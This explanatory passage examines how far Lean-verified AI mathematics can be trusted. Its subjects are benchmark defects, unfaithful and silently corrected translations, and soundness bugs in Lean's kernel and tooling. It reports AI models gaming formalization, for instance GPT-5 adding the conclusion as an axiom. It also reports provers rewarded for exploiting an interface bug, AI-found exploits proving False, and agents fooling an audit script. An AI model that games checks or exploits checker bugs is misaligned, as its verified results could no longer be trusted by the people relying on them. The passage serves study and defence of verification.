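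These counts do not give an error rate, so dividing them by 10,318 does not show that 47% of the problems are suspicious and 4% are broken. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, so the programs can count the same flaw several times. Two of the seven contain exactly the same statements and produced 74 warnings each. One statement can also set off several warnings, and many warnings are harmless, because a condition elsewhere in the problem may rule out a zero denominator. When an AI model rechecked the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed about 35% of them without dismissing any confirmed defect.

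Of the 398 proven defects, 199 appear to be axioms in ProverBench. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an AI prover might cite it instead of proving anything. This is a serious fault in a benchmark, but it doesn't mean that anyone mistranslated a problem. The programs also cannot detect when a translator has dropped half of an Olympiad question, so they certainly missed some errors.

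Unprovable statements may lower provers' scores less than one would expect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 such statements and tested two small provers on the repaired versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved only 3, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved only 2.

### Olympiad problems from English to proof

Ospanov and colleagues came close to measuring an error rate by checking all 488 problems in miniF2F by hand. In more than half, the Lean and English statements did not match. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been impossible to prove.

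One study tested how well AI would do if it entered miniF2F as a contest. One model reads the problem in English and writes a Lean statement, a second model proves the statement, and the proof earns credit only if the statement matches the original problem. The published accuracies for the two stages were 97% and 69%. If failures at the two stages were independent, about 67% of the problems should pass both, but only about 36% did.

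Part of the shortfall arises because the 97% figure came from an AI judge. Much of the rest arises because the benchmark's versions of the contest problems were often much easier than the originals. With Kimina as the translator and Goedel-V2 as the prover, 77.5% of the original test problems yielded a valid proof, but only 49.2% yielded a proof of something close enough to the contest problem. After the repairs, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, reducing the gap from 28 points to less than 5.

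The paper's summary reports 36% before the repair and 70% after it, but these numbers come from different provers. Goedel-V2's score rose from 49.2% to 69.7% after the repair, and a Kimina prover's rose from 35.2% to 58.6%. Ospanov and colleagues also made a stricter version of the benchmark in which the solver has to find the answer, as contestants do, instead of proving an answer that the problem supplies. Goedel-V2 scored 61.5% on this version.

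By contrast, the repairs lowered the scores of provers that start from the Lean statement, because many of those statements became harder. Goedel-V2's score on the test problems fell from 82.0% to 74.2%. Of 45 problems that had been oversimplified, it solved 42 before the repairs and 36 after, while an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, dropped from 21 to 10.

### 227 textbook theorems

Olympiad problems are an unusual kind of mathematics, and miniF2F is probably in many models' training data. Zhang and colleagues instead took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. None of the books contains any Lean. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

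The main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, get a draft from a specialized model and read Lean's error messages. It produced a compiling translation for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. One rejected translation was of a textbook statement that a certain function has a logarithm only if it sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version requires only that some shrinkable loop exist at the right place. A loop that stays at a single point always meets this requirement, so the condition doesn't restrict the function at all.

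Human reviewers checked both the translations the judges rejected and a sample of those they accepted. Three reviewers read all 67 rejected translations, and the majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful, so real translation errors account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points. One expert also read 70 of the accepted translations and found 67 faithful. If the same proportion holds for all the accepted translations, about 138 of the 227 statements (61%) were translated faithfully, and roughly three in ten of the translations that compiled were wrong.

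This rate is for one system, and others did better. Zhang and colleagues also tried Aristotle, the system that proved the easy version of Erdős problem 124, on 60 of the statements. One output was missing. Among the other 59 outputs, 53 compiled and 47 were judged faithful by a majority of the reviewers.

The newest models seem to do better still. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, translated the 227 statements in a single attempt without tools, and 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model, 11 to 13 points below the share that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections more closely. They attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the others to GPT-5.2's grading or flaws in the textbook statements. Lean proofs supported part of this by showing that nine pairs of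 translations GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent.

A judge's rejections mean less as translators improve. Suppose that a share e of the compiling translations is wrong, and that the judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it has few wrong translations to catch and many faithful ones to reject by mistake.

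However, nobody has shown that the new models are wrong only 1% of the time. No one reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded some of its own work. In a test against human labels, the review missed about one error in six. The textbooks are also public on GitHub, so both models may have been trained on them.

### Silent correction

Most of these measurements start from true statements, but people also want to use Lean to find their mistakes, which requires a translator to preserve those mistakes. In silent correction, the translator turns a false statement into a true one.

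Lean's error messages can lead a model to make this kind of change. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling translations of Zhang and colleagues' 227 statements, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When it could read the error messages and try again, 203 compiled, but the judges rejected 76. An error message only identifies what Lean won't accept, so the model can remove the error by altering the theorem instead of fixing the notation. The judges accepted 82.9% of the translations when the agent took one or two steps, but 11.5% when it took 19 to 24.

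Lee and colleagues saw much the same with the algebra exercises. In one attempt, GPT-5 wrote code that compiled for at least part of 44.1% of them, and a coding agent based on the same model reached 95.5% by retrying. An AI judge rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of the agent's as faithful. They didn't calibrate the judge against experts, so its percentages aren't reliable, but the comparison suggests that retrying improved compilation much more than faithfulness.

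*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that translates students' proofs into Lean, checks each step and reports back in English. In study sessions with 23 students from a linear algebra course, experts judged that the program had translated 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, or 19% (the paper prints 18%), compared with 18 of 1,038 correct steps, or 2%.

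In twelve of the unfaithful translations, the program corrected a student's mistake because Lean couldn't express it, despite instructions to keep mistakes. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. A translation containing that product wouldn't compile, and the program revised each translation until it did.

LeanSide translates each Lean step back into English for students, who recognized 83% of the unfaithful steps. Back-translation may work better here than it did on miniF2F because the person reading the English knows what the step was supposed to mean.

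Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested silent correction on a much larger scale in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human annotators had found free of errors, and had an AI model alter each step slightly to make it false. Three other models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked. Eight AI systems then translated both versions of every step into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. A proof of an altered step's translation is strong evidence that the system silently corrected the step, since the altered step should be false.

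In one example, a step assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and derives 45. An altered, false version of the step replaces 45 with 51. Kimina correctly translated the original with x as a real number, but it made x a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version of the false claim is vacuously true.

All four specialized translators that Cornish and colleagues tested made many silent corrections. Goedel was the best at translating correct steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce Lean statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer silent corrections.

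The benchmark combines the failures into one score,

U = ½R + ½P + F,

where R is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refuted, P is the share of altered steps whose translation it proved, and F is the share of all inputs that produced no usable Lean. U is a lower bound on unfaithfulness. The prover may fail to settle a statement, and a translation can be wrong without changing from true to false. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

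### Formalization gaming

If the same model writes the statement and the proof, it could also choose a translation that is easy to prove. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) call this formalization gaming in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* They count as gaming any unfaithful translation that lets a proof succeed when a faithful one would not, regardless of intent.

Researchers gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has some premises and a conclusion in English, and the model must decide whether the premises make the conclusion true, make it false or leave it undecided. The model writes the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. It has to invent most of the vocabulary, so no library limits how it translates the English. The crudest way to cheat is to add the conclusion to the axioms.

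When the models did everything in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. They told the models which answer to prove, sometimes a wrong one, and in one condition hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure. Of the 124 wrong answers that came with a proof, an AI judge attributed 95 to something other than the translation. The hint may have had some effect, since 17 of 49 wrong answers involved an unfaithful translation with it, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

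Kim and colleagues then split the task into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 broke this rule in 107 of 909 runs by adding axioms, usually after a proof attempt had failed. In more than half of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage is enough to catch this.

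DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. In one problem, a premise is that someone won at a certain place, and the conclusion is that they won at a certain event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, and wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom. But it then answered "uncertain", so adding the axiom doesn't look like an attempt to cheat.

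The finding of no systematic gaming depends on how well the methods used could detect it. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the AI judge missed the error. The finding also comes from two models that date from 2025.

### Library updates and competing copies

A faithful statement can become unfaithful without anyone editing it. Lean statements refer to Mathlib's definitions by name, so a change to a definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it. In the FormalMath problem about a sequence in which n divides aₙ, for example, the hypothesis is contradictory because Mathlib's list of divisors of 0 is empty. If a future version of Mathlib listed 0 as a divisor of itself, the hypothesis for n = 0 would become a₀ = 1, and the conclusion would become that 0 divides 1. The theorem would change from vacuous to false, although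 its text would stay the same.

Renamed definitions cause less harm because people notice when old statements stop compiling. Lee and colleagues' coding agent failed to compile 89 of the algebra exercises, many of them because Mathlib had changed after the model's training. Lee and colleagues tie their collection to one version of Lean and Mathlib. When they update it, they repeat the two-person review for every affected statement.

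Updating a statement by hand can also change it. ProofNet includes a theorem about perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. Mathlib had no definition of them when ProofNet came out, so the original statement defined them using closed sets and cluster points. A later version uses Mathlib's new definition, `Perfect`. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but in Lean someone has to prove this before using one in place of the other. Mathlib also has many theorems about `Perfect`, so proving the updated statement is a different task.

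Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, and these don't always contain the same problems. One version of a 1962 Olympiad problem assumes that √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) is greater than 1/2. Harmonic's version assumes that √(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) is greater than 1/2. Both theorems are true, but they give different bounds on x. Another problem is to compute 2 * 6, where a * b is defined as aᵇ + bᵃ. Two versions define this operation in Lean, but Harmonic's requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

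The number of defects also varies between versions of miniF2F. The automatic checks found 13 proven defects in a November 2023 copy of one repository, 6 in its current copy and none in Harmonic's version. Papers often don't say which version they used, so two provers with the same miniF2F score may have proved different theorems.

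## Errors in the proof checker itself

In the examples so far, Lean was right to accept the proof, and the problem was in the statement. But the kernel can also have bugs, as can the programs that pass proofs to it and report its results. Together they form the trusted base, everything that must work correctly for a checked result to be believed. In 2026, people found faults in several layers of Lean's trusted base, often with the help of AI.

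### From the kernel to the success message

A soundness bug is a defect in the kernel, the innermost layer, that lets it accept a proof of something false. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the usual demonstration is a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. A single soundness bug is enough to "prove" anything, because any conclusion follows from `False`, as it does from contradictory hypotheses.

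Even a kernel without bugs depends on the consistency of its logic. *Lean4Lean* (2024) credits Mario Carneiro with a 2019 consistency proof. That proof was on paper, and the January 2026 POPL conference abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* noted that nobody had yet formalized the soundness argument.

A proof also depends on its axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, the second picks an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets users treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Running `#print axioms` with a theorem's name lists every axiom its proof relies on, directly or through other theorems. Lean's editor shows blue tick marks beside a theorem even if an earlier lemma it uses is unfinished, but the Lean Language Reference explains that the unfinished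 lemma appears in the list as `sorryAx`. Invented axioms also appear by name, so the list would reveal whether a proof used one of the stray axioms in ProverBench.

The list of axioms doesn't show what the theorem means. It would contain nothing unusual for the placeholder version of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, where both ranks are defined as 0. It also won't show a soundness bug, because a proof that exploits one needs no extra axioms.

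Some proofs depend on a long calculation. The kernel can do the calculation itself, which is slow, or Lean can compile it to machine code, run it and accept the answer as an axiom. The faster method, native evaluation, adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with every fast substitute that a library provides for a slow function. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a faulty substitute that the security company Trail of Bits found while trying out an AI code-review tool based on GPT-5.6. For one extreme input to a function that extracts part of a string, the logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole string. An empty string therefore equalled a nonempty one, and the engineers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had no bug, and `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom,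 for the native calculation. Lean's developers finished fixing the mismatch five days after the report.

The user interface can also have errors even when the kernel works correctly. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches the library for useful facts could report success even though the theorem had never passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one for a miniF2F problem and two for problems in PutnamBench, which is drawn from a university mathematics competition. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) flagged another likely case from the same prover. That proof looked like a normal induction, but its main step tried several tactics and then fell back on the search command. Reinforcement learning that rewards a prover whenever Lean reports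 success can reinforce this use of the command without the prover understanding the bug.

The outermost layer is the script that reads Lean's output and reports the result. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), which uses Lean to check theorems about flight control, originally relied on a script that read the axiom lists from the build log. But a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, so it can print its own clean-looking axiom list. The developers assigned AI agents to attack the system, and the agents got a proof of `False` past the audit this way. The new audit queries Lean for the axioms directly, and the developers test it with a false axiom that it must reject.

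Jason Rute (2025) warned on the Lean users' forum against relying even on the direct query, because the code behind it belongs to the user interface and may have its own bugs. A build can also succeed because it never compiled the file containing the main theorem. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* include a check for this.

### How comparator checks a proof

The trusted file that comparator needs is called the challenge file. It states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the user also lists the axioms that a proof may use. The submitter supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

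1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can change on the computer, and exports the resulting definitions and proofs as data.
2. It compares the theorem in the two exports, including every definition the statement uses, so a submitter can't redefine "prime" to make the theorem easier.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The standard list leaves out those that native evaluation needs.
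4. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel again and, if the user has switched this on, through a separate checker called nanoda.

Nothing the solution prints while compiling affects the verdict. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say comparator does not address the old interface bug, but its documented steps seem to cover it. A theorem that never properly passed the kernel should fail when comparator replays it.

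*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of Erdős conjectures, accepts AI proofs only if they pass comparator. An AI agent could tamper with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, but only the text of its solution leaves the isolated environment where it works. The researchers still have to trust the kernel, comparator and the sandbox, which depends on the operating system and hardware. Users also need to avoid compiling the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because its code could alter the challenge file.

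Some challenges leave a blank for the solver to fill in, for example with "true" or "false" for an open conjecture. If the conjecture is the Riemann hypothesis, a solver could fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and correctly prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so according to its documentation, every such answer needs a further check, possibly by a person.

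### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly applies one rule. If the number is even, the procedure halves it, and if it is odd, the procedure multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that the procedure reaches 1 from every starting number, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

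On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another language, Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. Leonardo de Moura then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quoted at length on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

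The two checkers had unrelated defects. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of certain definitions of recursive data types. The software that prepares ordinary Lean source code for the kernel does make this check, so the disproof had to use a program to send a definition directly to the kernel. nanoda also made the check, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The part of the disproof's definition that Lean's kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

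Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda defect, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that the two discoveries came close together because AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, the defect also affected comparator users. With nanoda switched on, comparator's guarantee depends on at least one of the two kernels being correct, and neither was. The Lean manual's list of remaining assumptions covers only the case where one bug affects all the checkers, but the disproof succeeded with a different bug in each.

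Readers are suspicious of a claim to have refuted a famous conjecture. The same two defects would equally have allowed a "proof" of a statement that most mathematicians expect to be true, and readers would have had less reason to look for a bug.

### Other soundness bugs found in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of eight confirmed soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in less than eight weeks. The table combines the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, 4.32.2, 4.33.0 and 4.34.0, and counts each bug once, under the release that first fixed it.

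| Lean version | Release date in 2026 | Soundness bugs fixed | Effect on comparator or nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | One, found by Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | The Collatz bug | Comparator affected; nanoda lacked this bug but had its own |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | Three more, plus one possible bug | One of the three affected comparator unless it also used an external checker such as nanoda |
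| 4.34.0 | 14 September | Two in the kernel and one in the software it runs on | nanoda caught the false proofs from one kernel bug and accepted the one from the other |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find all three bugs fixed in version 4.34.0, and he reported them. In the first, the kernel stored the results of comparisons in a way that made later results depend on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this bug to construct two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. In the second, the kernel sometimes continued when it should have rejected a malformed expression, and nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

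The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. A counter could overflow and corrupt memory, which an attacker could use to prove `False` on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. Lean's developers also began requiring a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could make Lean accept false results.

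Selsam's three bugs each require a deliberately constructed input to exploit, so they pose little danger to a mathematician who checks only her own work. They are more serious for someone checking proofs from an untrusted source, such as an AI system.

Rocq had similar trouble in 2026, when people working with AI found seven soundness bugs in it. According to *Lean4Lean*, periodic news of such bugs in Rocq had led Lean's developers to want a simpler kernel in their original design, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. Lean 4 has a different kernel, which may account for some of the change since then. But the number of known bugs also depends on how hard people look, and before 2026 nobody could have a strong AI model search a kernel for days.

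### Smaller kernels

Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but questions how much Lean and Rocq build into their kernels. Both kernels have rules for recursive functions and data types. In HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of about 500 lines, code outside the kernel has to construct them from a few basic rules. A mistake in that code may make a construction fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

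The disagreement over whether a proof assistant should write out complete proofs goes back to the 1970s. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that in one tradition, the assistant writes out a complete low-level proof, which anyone who distrusts the assistant can check with their own program. In 1972, such proofs easily filled the memory available to Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF. Milner's later design, the LCF architecture, doesn't need to store them. It makes a theorem a special type of data that only the kernel can create, so the rest of the program can get one only by applying the kernel's rules.

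The Collatz bug supports Paulson's argument, because the missing check was in the kernel's handling of data types, which HOL Light does outside its kernel. At least one of the fixes in version 4.33.0 concerned the same part of Lean's kernel. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented the memory corruption or the string function's mismatch. Lean's users also want the kernel to evaluate functions efficiently, and moving that work outside the kernel would mean redesigning the system Mathlib is built on.

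### More kernels, and proofs about kernels

De Moura's answer is to have several independent checkers, which is possible because Lean stores complete proofs. In slides published in June, Lean (2026) argues that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean's developers also run the Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a checker for testing. One of the newer entries, written from scratch in Rust, took about 37 minutes to check Mathlib, according to the arena's page *Checker "kiota"*.

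In the postmortem, de Moura argued that checking with a second kernel still works, since the Collatz disproof needed a separate bug in each, but that users must keep both up to date. This argument is reasonable for nanoda but weaker for lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, which had the Collatz bug because its code for recursive data types was ported from the official kernel. Two checkers written in different languages can still share a mistake if one developer copied the other's method.

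The developers of lean4lean also aim to prove theorems about how their checker works, and the attempt has already uncovered a soundness bug. A proof could also show that the checker rejects every false proof, not just those that someone has tried. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) makes the same point about security, where no finite list of failed attacks can show that a program has no exploit.

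A verified checker would still have a trusted base. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof of the checker's correctness would need some assumption from outside Lean's logic. Another checker would have to check that proof, and the formal statement of correctness would have to match the intended meaning. The proof would cover the checker's code but not necessarily the compiler and runtime beneath it. For example, lean4lean uses the same Lean runtime that Selsam's memory bug affected.

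### Accidents and searches

Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 invalid proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a mathematician's tactic accidentally produces an invalid proof, without targeting either checker's weaknesses, the chance that both checkers accept it is one in 100 million.

The calculation changes when a person or an AI system keeps trying until a proof passes. They can test proofs against the first checker until one passes, which takes about 10,000 attempts on average, and then do the same with the second. If the two exploits fit into one proof, the search takes about 20,000 attempts instead of 100 million, so the second checker only doubles the work. These numbers are invented, and a real search would not try proofs at random, but the Collatz disproof did combine two defects in one proof.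 Nobody has shown that the model found them by testing each checker separately.

Exploits don't always combine so easily. An expression that gets past one checker may cause another to reject the proof, as happened when nanoda checked the OpenAI agent's two false proofs. Each additional checker that shares no code or methods with the others also means the searcher must find another bug. But a searcher gets plenty of help when the set of checkers is fixed and both the checkers and their bug reports are public. Old versions are especially easy to defeat because reports of bugs corrected later describe exploits that still work on them.

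It therefore matters whether a prover has access to a checker before it submits its proof. If developers train an AI prover on the verdicts of both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the training can reinforce proofs that exploit defects in either one. If they keep another checker out of training and the prover cannot run it, the prover has no verdicts from that checker to learn from. An exploit that gets past the others would then pass this one only by accident, unless they share a defect.

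## What was checked in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis proofs

Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs for two Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. People who hear that such a proof "is checked in Lean" may want to know whether the formal theorem is true, whether it is the theorem someone announced, and whether the formal proof follows the published written proof. A proof checker settles only the first. The formal theorem can be true even if its proof departs from the written one, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse part of it.

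### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid with constant density, velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and an external force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0.

The first is Newton's second law applied to a fluid, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth motion can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

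| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth | For some smooth start and some force, no smooth motion lasts forever |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Smooth | The same as C |

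On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a written proof of C and D along with a Lean formalization. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents reached the result roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, although its energy stays finite.

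The force is essential here, because a fluid at rest stays at rest if nothing pushes it. But allowing a force could also make the problem trivial. Take any velocity u that becomes infinite at some time T, pick a pressure p, and define the force as whatever makes the equation hold:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p.

For most choices of u, this f also becomes infinite at time T, which means pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The agents had to find a vortex for which the large terms on the right cancel and leave a force that is smooth even at T. A Lean statement that required f to be smooth only before T would therefore be nearly worthless. An expert comparing the Lean statement with Clay's should check that condition early.

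Statements A and C can both be true, since A concerns only fluids with no external force. OpenAI's result therefore leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. A forced breakdown satisfies the official wording of the Clay problem, because C and D explicitly allow a force. As with Erdős problem 124, the written problem included an option that many people weren't thinking about. Scientific American described forcing as "the often-ignored piece of the Clay problem", and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* left it to mathematicians to decide whether a forced breakdown satisfies Clay's formulation.

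### An extra derivative

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's written proof with the Lean code. It argues that the two proofs differ, so Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't establish the written proof. The paper makes no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

They begin with a much simpler theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) = 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Here the model silently corrected a proof rather than a statement. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

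Their first example from the Navier–Stokes proof is an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. Let F be a smooth function of two variables that repeats with period 1 in each variable and has average 0. Let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction:

N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂.

The equation Nφ = F has exactly one smooth solution φ with average 0, called N⁻¹F. The lemma bounds the derivatives of this solution using the derivatives of F. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are then:

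- OpenAI's paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code, in the same notation: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. To bound the solution itself (m = 0), the paper uses four derivatives of F and the Lean code uses five. The Lean version is weaker because it requires more information about F to reach the same conclusion.

The numbers 4 and 5 come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Applying N multiplies the coefficient of each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so solving the equation means dividing by this number. Because √2 is irrational, the number is 0 only for k = (0, 0), where F has no wave, but it can be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|). Dividing by it can therefore enlarge a coefficient by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by a further factor of about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. On the other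 hand, if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Altogether, the term for k is at most a constant times

(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺¹ / (1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/(1 + |k|)³.

The number of pairs k at distance about r from the origin is roughly proportional to r, so the whole sum behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean code instead uses a general-purpose lemma that requires j + 4 derivatives of F to control coefficients that have grown by a factor of (1 + |k|)ʲ. In two dimensions, j + 3 would be enough. Here j = m + 1, so the lemma requires m + 5 derivatives. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in related Lean results.

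The discrepancy looks minor because F is smooth, so both bounds are finite, and the calculation above suggests that the paper's sharper bound is also true. But the support for the sharper bound comes from following the written argument. If a later step of the written proof needs the bound with exactly four derivatives, the Lean estimate doesn't support it. As far as Bastounis and colleagues could find, the formal proof reaches its final theorem without the sharper bound.

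### A different method

In their second example, the Lean proof also uses a different method. Statement C requires that no smooth solution last forever, so finding one solution that breaks down isn't enough. Another solution with the same start and the same force might stay smooth. OpenAI's paper considers the difference w between two solutions and proves that w = 0. On the way, it bounds the effect of the pressure at a distance of about R from the origin. The two bounds are:

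- OpenAI's paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean code: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

B measures the size of w within a distance of about R, and A measures how steeply w changes there. The last terms of the two bounds agree when multiplied out, but only the Lean bound contains A, which can't be eliminated using the paper's relation between A and B.

The written proof cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof needs only an easier special case, but relying on that case requires an extra derivative of w, which brings A into the argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't say why the AI changed the argument. One possible reason is that a Lean proof can't just cite a theorem from a book, so an AI has an incentive to avoid any result it would first have to formalize.

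Their published chats show that they told GPT-6 Astra they were concerned about mistranslation before asking it to look for discrepancies. Leading questions like this can lead a chatbot to report problems that aren't there. However, they print the Lean code next to the written estimates, so readers can check the mismatches themselves. Their prediction that OpenAI's separate proof about the Euler equations contains similar mismatches is much less well supported, since they had made only preliminary examinations.

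### Why the theorem can stand without the written proof

Bastounis and colleagues describe how such mismatches arise. An AI system starts with a faithful Lean statement and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, whether or not the result follows the written proof. If the written proof has a gap, the AI must fill it or find another route. If it is correct but awkward to formalize, a different argument may be quicker.

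The accepted Lean proof establishes the theorem but provides little evidence about whether the written proof is correct. If the Lean statement matches C, a reader can rely on the Lean proof to know that C is true, but not to justify citing Lemma 8.6 in another paper.

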